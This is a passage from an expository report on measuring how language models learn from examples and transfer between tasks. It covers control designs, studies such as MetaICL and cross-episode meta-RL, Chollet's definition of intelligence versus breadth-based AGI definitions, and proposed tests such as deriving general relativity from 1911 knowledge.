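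The existing scores don't supply this control. Astra's 36-point difference between the two harnesses at maximum effort doesn't isolate the gain from memory, because the Standard harness still carries notes from one level to the next. It also removes private reasoning in the middle of a level, which disrupts plans that the agent is carrying out. A reset between levels avoids that disruption and preserves what the agent learns within a level, so comparing runs with and without the reset measures only the gain from what the agent carries over from earlier levels.

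Running all 55 semi-private games would give a reasonably precise average gain. If the standard deviation of gains across games were 20 points, the standard error would be about 2.7 points. Running the control as well would at least double the cost, since an agent without its memory usually needs more moves.

ARC Prize could recruit new testers, start them directly on a later level, and compare them with testers who had played from the beginning. The difference would show how much people gain from playing the earlier levels, which could then be compared with the agent's gain. The comparison should include everyone who reached or started on that level, because counting only those who finished it would leave out the people who found it hardest.

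## Measuring whether one task helps a model learn the next

The early levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game prepare a player for later levels of the same game. It is harder to tell whether learning one task makes a model better at learning a different one. The earlier task can give the model a head start, meaning a higher zero-shot score on the new task. It can also produce a transfer gain, meaning the model learns more from the new task's own examples.

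The invented operation gluv, used earlier, adds two numbers and then an extra amount that depends on the last digit of the first. Suppose plim, the other invented operation, multiplies two numbers and then adds an extra amount that depends on the last digit of the second, using ten newly drawn amounts. The tester puts solved gluv problems at the start of the prompt and then tests the model on plim, with and without sixteen plim examples. In the control condition, filler text of the same length replaces the gluv problems.

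| Start of the prompt | Plim, no examples | Plim, 16 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluv problems | 30% | 62% | 32 points |
| Filler text | 28% | 50% | 22 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 12 points | 10 points |

In symbols,

head start = S(0 | gluv) − S(0 | filler) = 30 − 28 = 2 points

transfer gain = G(16 | gluv) − G(16 | filler) = 32 − 22 = 10 points

The two add up to the 12-point difference in final scores. The tester should report both, because the transfer gain alone can mislead. If the gluv problems had raised the zero-shot score on plim to 45% and the final score were still 62%, the transfer gain would be −5 points, even though the model did better at both points on the curve.

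The starting scores are close enough here that the choice of scale hardly matters. Normalised gain is 46% after gluv and 31% after filler, and the changes in log-odds are 1.34 and 0.94. If the ten-point gap closes, with both curves reaching 70% after 64 examples, gluv only made the model learn plim faster. If the gap remains, gluv helped the model learn something about plim that it would otherwise have missed.

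With 200 separate questions in each of the four runs, a transfer gain of 10 points would not be statistically significant.

### What to put before the new task

Filler text keeps the prompts equally long, but the gluv problems also show the model the answer format and reveal that the tester is using made-up operations with hidden rules. To separate these effects from learning gluv itself, the tester can add a second control by redrawing the extra amounts in the gluv problems for every example. Suppose the model gains 22 points on plim after filler, 28 after the inconsistent gluv problems and 32 after the real ones. The real problems then add ten points over filler, but only four of those depend on gluv having consistent amounts.

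The tester also has to decide what the two tasks may share. If plim used the same ten extra amounts as gluv, the gluv problems would reveal part of the answer to plim. With new amounts, the model can carry over only the idea that a digit determines the amount. Running the tasks in the opposite order is also useful, because gluv may help with plim more than plim helps with gluv.

### Meta-in-context learning in GPT-3

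Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, tested whether a series of tasks in one prompt improves the learning of later ones, which they called meta-in-context learning. Their prompt described five machines, each with its own function, and gave a version of GPT-3 five pairs of inputs and outputs for each machine. The model predicted each output before seeing it. The functions were straight lines with slopes of around −2 and intercepts of around −100, chosen because GPT-3 was biased towards positive, increasing functions.

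Over 100 simulations, the squared error fell both within tasks and from one task to the next. In a regression of squared error on example number and task number, the coefficient was −30.6 for example number and −13.3 for task number. Examples and tasks were both numbered from one to five, so moving to the next task reduced the error a little less than half as much as seeing another example of the current one.

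To see what had changed, the researchers asked GPT-3 for predictions before each new task. It predicted decreasing functions after two tasks and intercepts of around −100 after three. In the terms used for ideal learners, the earlier tasks had corrected its prior. A better prior can improve the first prediction as well as later ones, so the average error on a task doesn't separate a better starting point from faster learning during the task.

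In a second experiment, GPT-3 made ten plays in each of five imaginary casinos, choosing between two slot machines each time. It lost less to poor choices in the later casinos, although the coefficient for casino number was only about a seventh of the coefficient for play number. Its average estimate of a machine's payout fell from 545 points before the first casino to 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true mean of zero. It also chose the machine that seemed better more consistently, which suggests that its strategy changed as well as its estimates.

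On more realistic tasks, earlier tasks seem to help mostly before the model has seen any examples of the new one. On 42 real-world datasets, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that most of the improvement was in zero-shot predictions, because GPT-3 had learned from earlier tasks what range the answers fell in. On science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam, examples from other subjects also helped most when the prompt contained none from the subject being tested. Part of that benefit may have come from showing the model how to answer a multiple-choice question.

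The study had no filler control. MPT-30b showed the effect, but the smaller GPT-3 models, Falcon-40b and the Llama-2 models did not. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current frontier models. The closest recent test is in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). The prompt contained three presentations of a task, each with a 500-step random walk around a five-by-five grid and three worked examples, followed by a question. The models did poorly, but every presentation used the same grid and symbols, so the test measured repeated practice more than transfer to a new task.

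### Comparing models trained with and without a task

Transfer can also happen in training, where a task changes the model's weights and may affect how it learns from prompts afterwards. The ideal experiment trains two models that differ in one respect. Both start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, except that task A appears in one model's data and neutral material of equal length replaces it in the other's. The tester then draws both models' learning curves on tasks that neither has met:

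transfer gain from A = G(k | trained with A) − G(k | trained without A)

Each version needs several training runs, because two runs on identical data can still produce slightly different models if their random starting conditions differ.

*MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) had already run a similar experiment on groups of tasks. It trained GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) on collections of language tasks, using prompts that each held sixteen solved examples and a seventeenth to complete. A comparison model trained on the same tasks one question at a time, without examples. The study then tested both models on tasks not used in training.

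The scores in the table give only a rough split between head start and transfer gain, because the zero-shot score after training comes from the comparison model and the 16-shot score comes from the model trained with examples.

| Training tasks and test tasks | Before training, 0 to 16 examples | After training, 0 to 16 examples | Head start | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 large datasets, tested on 26 small ones | 34.8 to 38.2 | 35.6 to 43.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
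| 37 question-answering tasks, tested on 22 others | 40.2 to 40.1 | 45.7 to 46.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 33 tasks of other kinds, tested on question answering | 40.2 to 40.1 | 36.0 to 38.5 | −4.2 | 2.6 |
| 55 tasks of other kinds, tested on whether one sentence follows from another | 25.5 to 34.0 | 40.7 to 49.0 | 15.2 | −0.2 |

When the training and test tasks were both question answering, almost all the benefit was a higher zero-shot score. In the third row, the transfer gain is positive, but the trained model finished below the untrained one because training lowered its zero-shot score by more than the examples made up for. The last row has by far the largest improvement, but the examples added no more after training than before it.

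### How many tasks, and which ones

Min and colleagues also trained models on 7, 15 or 30 of the 61 datasets, with ten random selections of each size. Training on more tasks helped on average, but results varied considerably with the choice of tasks. They also compared thirteen varied tasks with thirteen similar ones, which covered only sentiment, topics and hate speech. With sixteen examples, the model trained on the varied set scored 45.6 and the model trained on the similar set scored 38.8. The corresponding comparison models scored 35.2 and 29.9 zero-shot, a gap of 5.3 points, so the gains over zero-shot differed by only 1.5 points. The model trained on the varied set also scored higher than the one trained on all 61 datasets, which had reached 43.3.

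Researchers can use many more tasks when they train small models from scratch. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by mixing the pixels in a different random way for each task and reassigning the labels. A transformer trained on few tasks memorised them, while one trained on more used the examples in its context to identify which training task it faced. A transformer learned unseen tasks only when it was large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks. It could then learn to classify pictures of clothing as well as a model trained on clothing could.

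*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a similar change in linear regression. Each task had its own eight coefficients, and the model saw up to sixteen noisy examples. A model trained on few tasks predicted as though every new task were one of them. When there were many training tasks, the model's predictions approached those of ridge regression, the optimal method when the coefficients can take any values.

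The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks changed direction between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks, the extra training made the model worse at new ones because it relied more on the tasks it had trained on, while with more tasks it made the model better at new ones. The model began to improve on new tasks at a much smaller number, about 64 tasks. The turning point was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller model, and it roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled.

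A developer can't use these thresholds to work out how many tasks a language model needs. The thousands of regression tasks differ only in their coefficients. Min and colleagues found benefits from thirteen tasks, but their model had already trained on ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks and count them.

Recent theory helps explain why adding training tasks doesn't always improve in-context learning. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression. More training tasks reduced the error when the training and test tasks varied in similar ways, but could increase it when they didn't. With few training tasks, the model could do better when those tasks concentrated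 on the most common kinds of variation than when they matched the test distribution.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) reports a related trade-off. Including more extreme tasks in training makes it easier for a model to identify an unusual task from its examples, but weakens generalisation when training data is limited. Adding the same task could therefore help one model and harm another, depending on the rest of their training data.

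### Synthetic documents that changed how models use a prompt

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports training experiments on language models that come closer to the ideal design. In the main test, the prompt defines word endings. For example, "big" adds "or", "one" adds "um" and "many" adds "nak". The prompt shows "big one zud" as "zud-or-um" and asks for "big many wug". A model that applies the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the ending from the closest example answers "wug-or-um".

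The researchers continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model, on either ordinary text or text in which they had replaced 3% with synthetic documents containing definitions of endings, followed by questions about them. Of the probability that the original model assigned to either the copied answer or the correct form, 82% went to the copied answer. With the synthetic documents, that share fell to nearly zero within 50 million tokens, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time, up from almost never. With ordinary text alone, it kept copying. Real passages that merely contained definitions did not help either.

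Only about 1.5 million of those 50 million tokens were synthetic. By the end of training the model was almost always right, but its loss on general text had changed by less than 0.001, so a developer who tracked only that loss would have missed the improvement.

Five larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, received similar training through small add-on sets of weights. All five reached or came close to a perfect score on the word-ending test, but they didn't reliably improve on other tests of combining rules, and two got worse on one of them.

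A second experiment used exercises that a language model had written from real documents. Each exercise defined a label, term or rule and asked a question that could be answered only from that definition. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises and another on the original documents for comparison. They then tested how well both copies classified texts with made-up labels. The exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points on one dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third. The exercises had no effect on the word-ending test and slightly lowered scores on some reasoning tests.

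Because the labels are made up, neither model could know what they meant without examples, so both should score near chance without them. The differences in accuracy should therefore be close to transfer gains, although confirming this would take a zero-shot run. The evidence comes from small models and favours narrow transfer, since training improved the particular way of using a prompt that the training documents required.

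### Adding reinforcement-learning environments

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning in environments, which are programs that set problems and check the answers. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in a greater variety of environments helps models in new ones. They built 400 environments, with problems such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku and finding integrals, and set 50 aside for testing. They then trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining 350, keeping the rest of the training the same.

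All four models did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. Since one environment can generate unlimited problems, the improvement must come from variety rather than the amount of data. But the models got no practice in the new environments, so the test measured only their initial performance and not whether they would learn faster. The researchers also used only one selection of environments of each size, whereas the *MetaICL* results varied considerably between selections. The same team wrote all 400 environments, so some of the unseen ones may resemble the training ones.

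Testing how fast a model learns requires several attempts at each new problem. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on five games: rock paper scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model had three attempts at each problem with its whole history in context, and its reward was the number of successes. This rewards exploration, because information from a failed first attempt can help the model succeed in the next two. They trained a second copy on the same games with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each attempt separately.

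The researchers then gave the models 256 mazes and 256 codes from the guessing game Mastermind, neither of which had been in training. The table shows how often each model succeeded on its third attempt.

| Model | Maze (%) | Mastermind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 22 | 27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45 | 21 |
| Reward over three attempts | 55 | 59 |

The model trained with the three-attempt reward improved with each attempt in both games. The maze or code stayed the same across attempts, so easier problems can't explain the improvement. The model with ordinary training started somewhat better than the original model, but then levelled off or got worse. Both had trained on the same five games, but only the model with the three-attempt reward gained the ability to learn from failed attempts.

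In both Wordle and Mastermind, the player tries to find a hidden sequence using feedback on each guess. This similarity weakens the claim that Mastermind was entirely new. But both trained models had practised Wordle, and only one improved at Mastermind, so the similarity alone doesn't explain the result.

Lin and colleagues also report that a version with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2. That comparison is less reliable because they chose the 14-billion-parameter model's best checkpoint by its third-attempt score on the test games. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a frontier model.

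*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* describes a similar method in which later successes count for less. The credit for attempt n is

reward(n) + γ × reward(n+1) + γ² × reward(n+2) + …

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, each attempt stands alone, as in ordinary training. That 2025 paper also has the model reflect on each attempt before the next.

None of these studies ran the most relevant experiment, which is to vary the number of training environments and measure how well models learn over repeated attempts in new ones. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of environments but did not measure learning over repeated attempts. Lin and colleagues measured it but trained on only five games, and they say that adding more is a natural next step. A combined experiment could train models on, say, 5, 50 and 500 environments with a reward over several attempts, then compare their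 learning curves in new environments.

Good evidence on transfer is still scarce. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers mostly test agents trained with reinforcement learning on tasks and interfaces similar to the ones used in training. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that studies often increase the number of tasks or environments but keep the same harness. Some of a model's improvement may depend on the harness it trained with, so a test of transfer should include one it did not train with.

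### Why one task's effect on a frontier model is hard to detect

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 environments, which together raise its average gain on new tasks by 10 points. If they contributed equally, each would add 0.01 points. Suppose also that the difference in gain between models trained with and without one environment has a standard deviation of 5 points across test tasks. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the effect would take

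7.85 × 5² / 0.01² ≈ 2 million test tasks

Even that would compare only two particular models. If random differences between training runs made the average gain vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the developer would need about 39,000 runs with the environment and another 39,000 without it.

An environment's contribution also depends on which other environments the model trains on. Suppose A and B train the same skill, and the gain rises by 4 points whether the model trains on one or both. Removing only one makes no difference, but removing both lowers the gain by 4 points. If the model trains on A first, A appears to contribute all 4 points and B none. Averaging over both orders gives each 2 points, but with 1,000 environments there are far too many orders to try.

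It is unclear what would count as a model trained without the task. Lampinen and colleagues argue that models will learn some form of in-context learning from any training data in which earlier material helps to predict later material. If a developer removed every deliberate exercise, a model would therefore still develop this ability from ordinary books and web pages, and it would learn the same skill as the missing task from some of them.

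Outsiders can't run the experiment on closed models. They can compare two releases, but these usually differ in many ways, including data, size and training method. A developer's fine-tuning service, where one exists, lets them add a task but not remove one. With an open model, they can train on an added task and compare the effect with that of training on matched filler, as Yang and colleagues did. Models trained only on old text would be a cleaner starting point for modern tasks.

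### What a laboratory could measure

A developer can save a frontier model partway through training and train several branches from that point, each with different environments. It can also leave out whole groups of environments, such as all the card games, which should have larger effects than single environments. Suppose it sorts its environments into ten groups and trains twenty branches, each on a random half of the groups, with every group appearing in ten branches. It can then use all twenty branches to estimate each group's effect, averaged over different combinations of the other groups. If training noise has a standard deviation of half a point, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so the developer could detect an effect of about 0.6 points.

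Each branch needs a learning curve on newly invented tasks, starting from zero examples, so that the developer can separate a head start from a transfer gain. Developers also have the model's exact probabilities and can look inside it. Yang and colleagues looked inside saved versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B by blocking its access to selected words in the prompt. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, the requested word began to influence the answer more than the closest example did. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so a tester who saw only the model's answers would have noticed the change about a trillion tokens late.

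Branches that start late in training measure what a group of environments adds to a model that has already learned a lot. The same group might have had a larger effect earlier, when fewer other tasks had taught the same skills. A developer could check this by training small models from scratch with and without the group, but the results might not hold for frontier-size models.

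## What a learning score says about general intelligence

If a model learns new operations, languages and games from very few examples, people who define intelligence as the ability to learn would count this as direct evidence of general intelligence. Those who define it as high performance across many fields would treat learning as one ability among several.

### Intelligence as learning efficiency

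François Chollet argued for the first view in 2019. Developers can improve a system at almost any fixed task by adding training data or built-in knowledge, so a program can beat every human at chess and still be unable to learn draughts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* says developers can "buy" skill this way, which hides how well the system itself generalises. Chollet instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", accounting for what the system already knew, how much experience it needed and how hard the tasks were.

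In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ q(C) × D / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill the system must reach on a task, and ω is how much we value that skill. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and q(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula.

The remaining terms depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Each is a fraction of that length:

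- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system has before it starts.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information in the training data that the system does not yet have, added up over the whole of training.
- D, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest program that fits the training data supplies.

Suppose a solution is 100 bits long. A quick learner starts with 20 bits, learns 40 from the training data after seeing them once, and works out the other 40 itself. Its ratio, D / (P + E), is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.67. A well-informed but slow learner starts with 80 bits, learns another 10 from the data after seeing them five times, and works out the last 10. Its ratio is 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.08, although both systems end up equally skilled.

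If the slow system had retained the 10 bits immediately, its ratio would still be only 0.11. Most of the difference therefore comes from how much of the solution it had at the start. A system that already has the whole solution scores zero, because D is zero.

### What a tester can measure

| Term | Can a tester measure it for a frontier model? |
|---|---|
| Skill, θ | Yes, with an ordinary test |
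| Value, ω, and curricula, C | The tester chooses them |
| Experience, E | Partly, by counting examples or actions, but not the useful information in each |
| Priors, P | No |
| Difficulty, D | No, because it depends on what the model already knows |

Secrecy about training data is one obstacle to calculating P, but even a developer with complete records couldn't do it, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. The F-ICL benchmark could list every program in a tiny language, but nobody can list every program for a board game or a human language.

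ARC Prize tries to limit the priors instead of measuring them. Its puzzles require only basic concepts, such as objects and counting, that people acquire in early childhood. But practice on similar puzzles is also a prior. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they believe exposure to the earlier ARC puzzles helped frontier models, but they could not measure by how much.

The same report describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, and it solved 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 test set. Frontier models score far higher on such puzzles, but CompressARC might still rank above them on Chollet's formula because it has no pretraining. But its designers' knowledge of grid puzzles also counts as a prior, so we can't say which system is more intelligent in Chollet's sense without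 a value for P.

The learning scores in earlier sections have the same limitation. Suppose two models both reach 60% on gluv, the invented arithmetic operation, after three examples. They have the same sample complexity even if one was trained on thousands of similar operations, but Chollet's formula would give that model a lower value. A learning score is good evidence of intelligence in his sense only when the models being compared started with similar relevant knowledge.

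### Intelligence as breadth of performance

On the rival view, how a system acquired its abilities doesn't matter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The domains come from a leading psychological theory of human abilities and include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed.

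GPT-4 scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, now more than a year old, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and seven for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes finding a rule from examples. It earned none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information.

Learning therefore matters under this definition, but a model with no long-term learning could still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. They regard very long contexts as a workaround for missing long-term memory, so an agent that improved at a board game by rereading its notes would probably earn few points for storage.

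Other definitions are economic. ARC Prize quotes a popular one, "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work", but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish economic value from intelligence, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. On an economic definition, a learning score matters only to the extent that the work requires learning.

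A system can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on a psychological profile or on skill acquisition, and could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are less certain than the general point that the definitions measure different things.

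### A system that knows nearly everything and learns slowly

Suppose a system can pass any university exam but needs 500 examples to learn gluv, which a person can learn from twenty. On Chollet's view, the system has a lot of skill but little intelligence. If it got full marks in nine domains of the ten-domain test and 10% of the marks in the tenth, memory storage, it would still score 91% overall.

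That total depends on letting strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the idea that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and compares models using a family of averages. With domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, the general form is

average = [(s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

A lower p gives more weight to the weakest domains.

| Type of average | p | Score of the slow learner |
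|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 91% |
| Geometric | Approaching 0 | 79% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 53% |

So even people who agree to judge intelligence by breadth can disagree about this system.

An employer might care more about how often the work changes. Suppose the slow learner gets 98% of familiar tasks right but only 30% of new ones, while a quick learner with less knowledge gets 75% of both. The slow learner does better overall until new tasks make up about a third of the work.

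*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of it. This seems the most defensible way to read a learning score. A high score is evidence of an ability that most definitions of intelligence include, but a system that scores low still has the abilities it already had.

### Practice gains and intelligence in people

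The psychologist Herbert Woodrow reported in 1946 that gains from practice were only weakly related to intelligence-test scores. If intelligence were simply the ability to learn, people with high scores should gain more from practice.

Unreliable gains could explain part of this. Measurement error weakens an observed correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the gain × reliability of the intelligence test)

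Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. If the gain has a reliability of 0.5, as in the earlier example of difference scores, the observed correlation will be about 0.34. If the gain has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.21.

A weak correlation can appear even without measurement error. If scores are equally spread out before and after practice,

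correlation of gain with intelligence = (r_after − r_before) / √[2(1 − r)]

where r_before and r_after are the correlations of intelligence with the two scores, and r is the correlation between the scores themselves. If intelligence correlates at 0.5 with both scores, its correlation with the gain is exactly zero. The more intelligent people start ahead and stay ahead by the same distance. They may well have learned faster in the past, but that earlier learning is already in their starting scores.

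Likewise, a language model that learned a great deal in training may have a high zero-shot score and little left to gain. A weak correlation between gains and general capability would therefore not show that learning is unimportant to capability.

Dynamic testing is meant to measure learning more directly. A tester gives a person some problems, teaches them how to solve such problems, and then tests them again. Some versions count how many hints the person needs, which is similar to counting the examples a model needs. One aim is to identify people whose ordinary scores are low because they had few chances to learn. These measures sometimes improve predictions of later achievement, but sometimes add little to an ordinary test.

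Part of the difficulty is that researchers use different scores. The score after teaching is usually more reliable than the gain, but it also includes what the person knew beforehand. A study that uses it may therefore find a strong link with intelligence that has little to do with learning during the test.

### Whether learning scores share a common factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor. If models' learning scores were also correlated across many tests, a model's score on one test could be some evidence of how well it learns in general.

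AI performance scores show this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40–60% in people. Some of this reflects progress, because newer models are better at almost everything, but one factor still accounted for 77% after the trend over time was removed. These results are provisional because the sample is small.

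The pattern also holds across a wider range of tests. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between those in different categories and 0.79 between those in the same category. It warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover a long period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

None of this shows that learning has a common factor, because most of these benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how much it learned. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who also found a strong general factor but thought "achievement" described it better than "intelligence."

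The closest evidence on learning comes from EBR-bench, the board-game test with practice rounds. Epoch AI plots each model's final game score against its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The chart shows which models play better or worse than their general capability would predict. But a final score includes whatever the model could do before practising. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists EBR-bench among the index's 59 benchmarks, so a small part of the agreement between the score and the index comes from this overlap.

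Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores, which suggests that learning improves with general capability to some extent. However, Epoch AI reports this as a general observation and gives no correlation to show how close the link is.

Different learning tests may also rank the same models differently. On RosettaBench, the test with invented words for Python, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its ordinary score than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. On Continual Learning Bench, with the whole history in context, it gained the least of the three. Three models are far too few to rule out a common factor, especially since their reasoning budgets probably differed, but the difference in rankings is a reason not to treat either test as a measure of learning in general.

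Nobody appears to have studied the question directly. A researcher could give many models several unrelated learning tests, calculate a gain on each, and check whether the gains still correlate after allowing for general capability. For two tests that each correlate at c with capability and at r with each other, the remaining correlation is

(r − c²) / (1 − c²)

If c is 0.75 and r is 0.6, the remaining correlation is only 0.09, so the two gains have little in common beyond general capability. If r is 0.8 instead, the remaining correlation is 0.54, which would suggest a separate ability to learn.

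Such a study would need to measure gains precisely and include many models. If the gains on both tests had a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation between even two perfectly related abilities would be only 0.5. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around that correlation would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. Models from the same developer also share training data and methods, so 20 releases provide less evidence than 20 independent models would.

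### Using one rule in five ways

Another way to judge how general learning is would be to see what a model can do with a rule it has just inferred. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this with ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and normally asks the solver to apply the same change to a new grid. PotARCin adds five other tasks:

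- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five new pairs follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of 400 public puzzles in the normal way but completed all five other tasks for only 37.6% of them. Kimi K2.5 solved only 63.4% in the normal way but completed all five tasks for 38.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many as Claude in the normal way and completed all five tasks for 20.6 percentage points more of the puzzles. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new puzzles, and none of the five models they tested completed all five tasks for more than 8% of these.

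Some of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. Trying each of the five tasks once produced at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying one task five times. Most of the failures therefore look like ordinary variation between attempts, and using different tasks added about five percentage points. Without the task of inventing a new pair, the two rates were almost equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

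Beger and colleagues also conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another task, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. This figure adds little evidence, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. They also ran each task in a fresh context, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its earlier program, and it may have inferred a different rule.

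The results show that these models use the rule less reliably than a correct answer on a normal ARC puzzle suggests. The results are weaker evidence that the models lack understanding, because most of the models ran at low reasoning effort and there are no human scores on the five tasks for comparison.

A tester could adapt the method to gluv by keeping the sixteen examples in the prompt and asking the model to state the extra amounts, find a mistake in a worked answer, and work out a missing number from the result. If all three questions were asked in the same context, it would be harder to attribute a failure to the model having to infer the rule again.

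### Deriving general relativity from 1911 knowledge

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious test. Testers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff would limit the model's prior knowledge, the term that testers can't measure for today's frontier models.

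By 1911, many of the ingredients were available. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. A model would have to recognize that these were related and find the right equations.

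Success would be strong evidence that a model can go well beyond its training data. It would be hard to dismiss as recall if the training text really stopped in 1911. The vintage model talkie, whose cutoff was the end of 1930, could still produce some later history, so a tester would have to search the training data carefully for physics from after 1911.

The tester's own knowledge could also leak into the result. A prompt that suggests treating gravity as curved spacetime gives away much of the answer. Running the model thousands of times and picking the attempt most like Einstein's theory also relies on the tester knowing the answer. The model should choose one final theory itself and use it to make predictions, such as the extra shift of about 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit.

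A model that succeeded might still not be generally intelligent. On the breadth view, a brilliant physicist could lack ability in several of the ten domains. On Chollet's view, one task is a very small sample, and the model might have used far more text and computation than a person could. The test also wouldn't measure how much the model gains from examples, because the model would mostly be reasoning from what it had learned in training.

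Failure would show much less. A model with human-level intelligence could still fail, since hardly any people could have derived the theory in 1911 and Einstein needed several more years. The model could also fail because it had too little training text. A 1911 cutoff would leave even less text than talkie had, and talkie had only a small fraction of what a current frontier model trains on.

A teaching control would make failure easier to interpret. The tester could give a second copy of the model an early explanation of general relativity and ask it to solve new problems with the theory. If the second copy succeeded, the first copy's failure would suggest that the model had trouble discovering the theory. If the second copy also failed, the model was probably too weak for the original test to be informative.

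An even better test would use many discoveries from 1912 to 1930, ranging from modest extensions of known work to new theories. The tester could give the model progressively more of the evidence and reasoning behind each one. The amount of help the model needed would give a learning curve for each discovery, whereas the original test gives only a single pass or fail.
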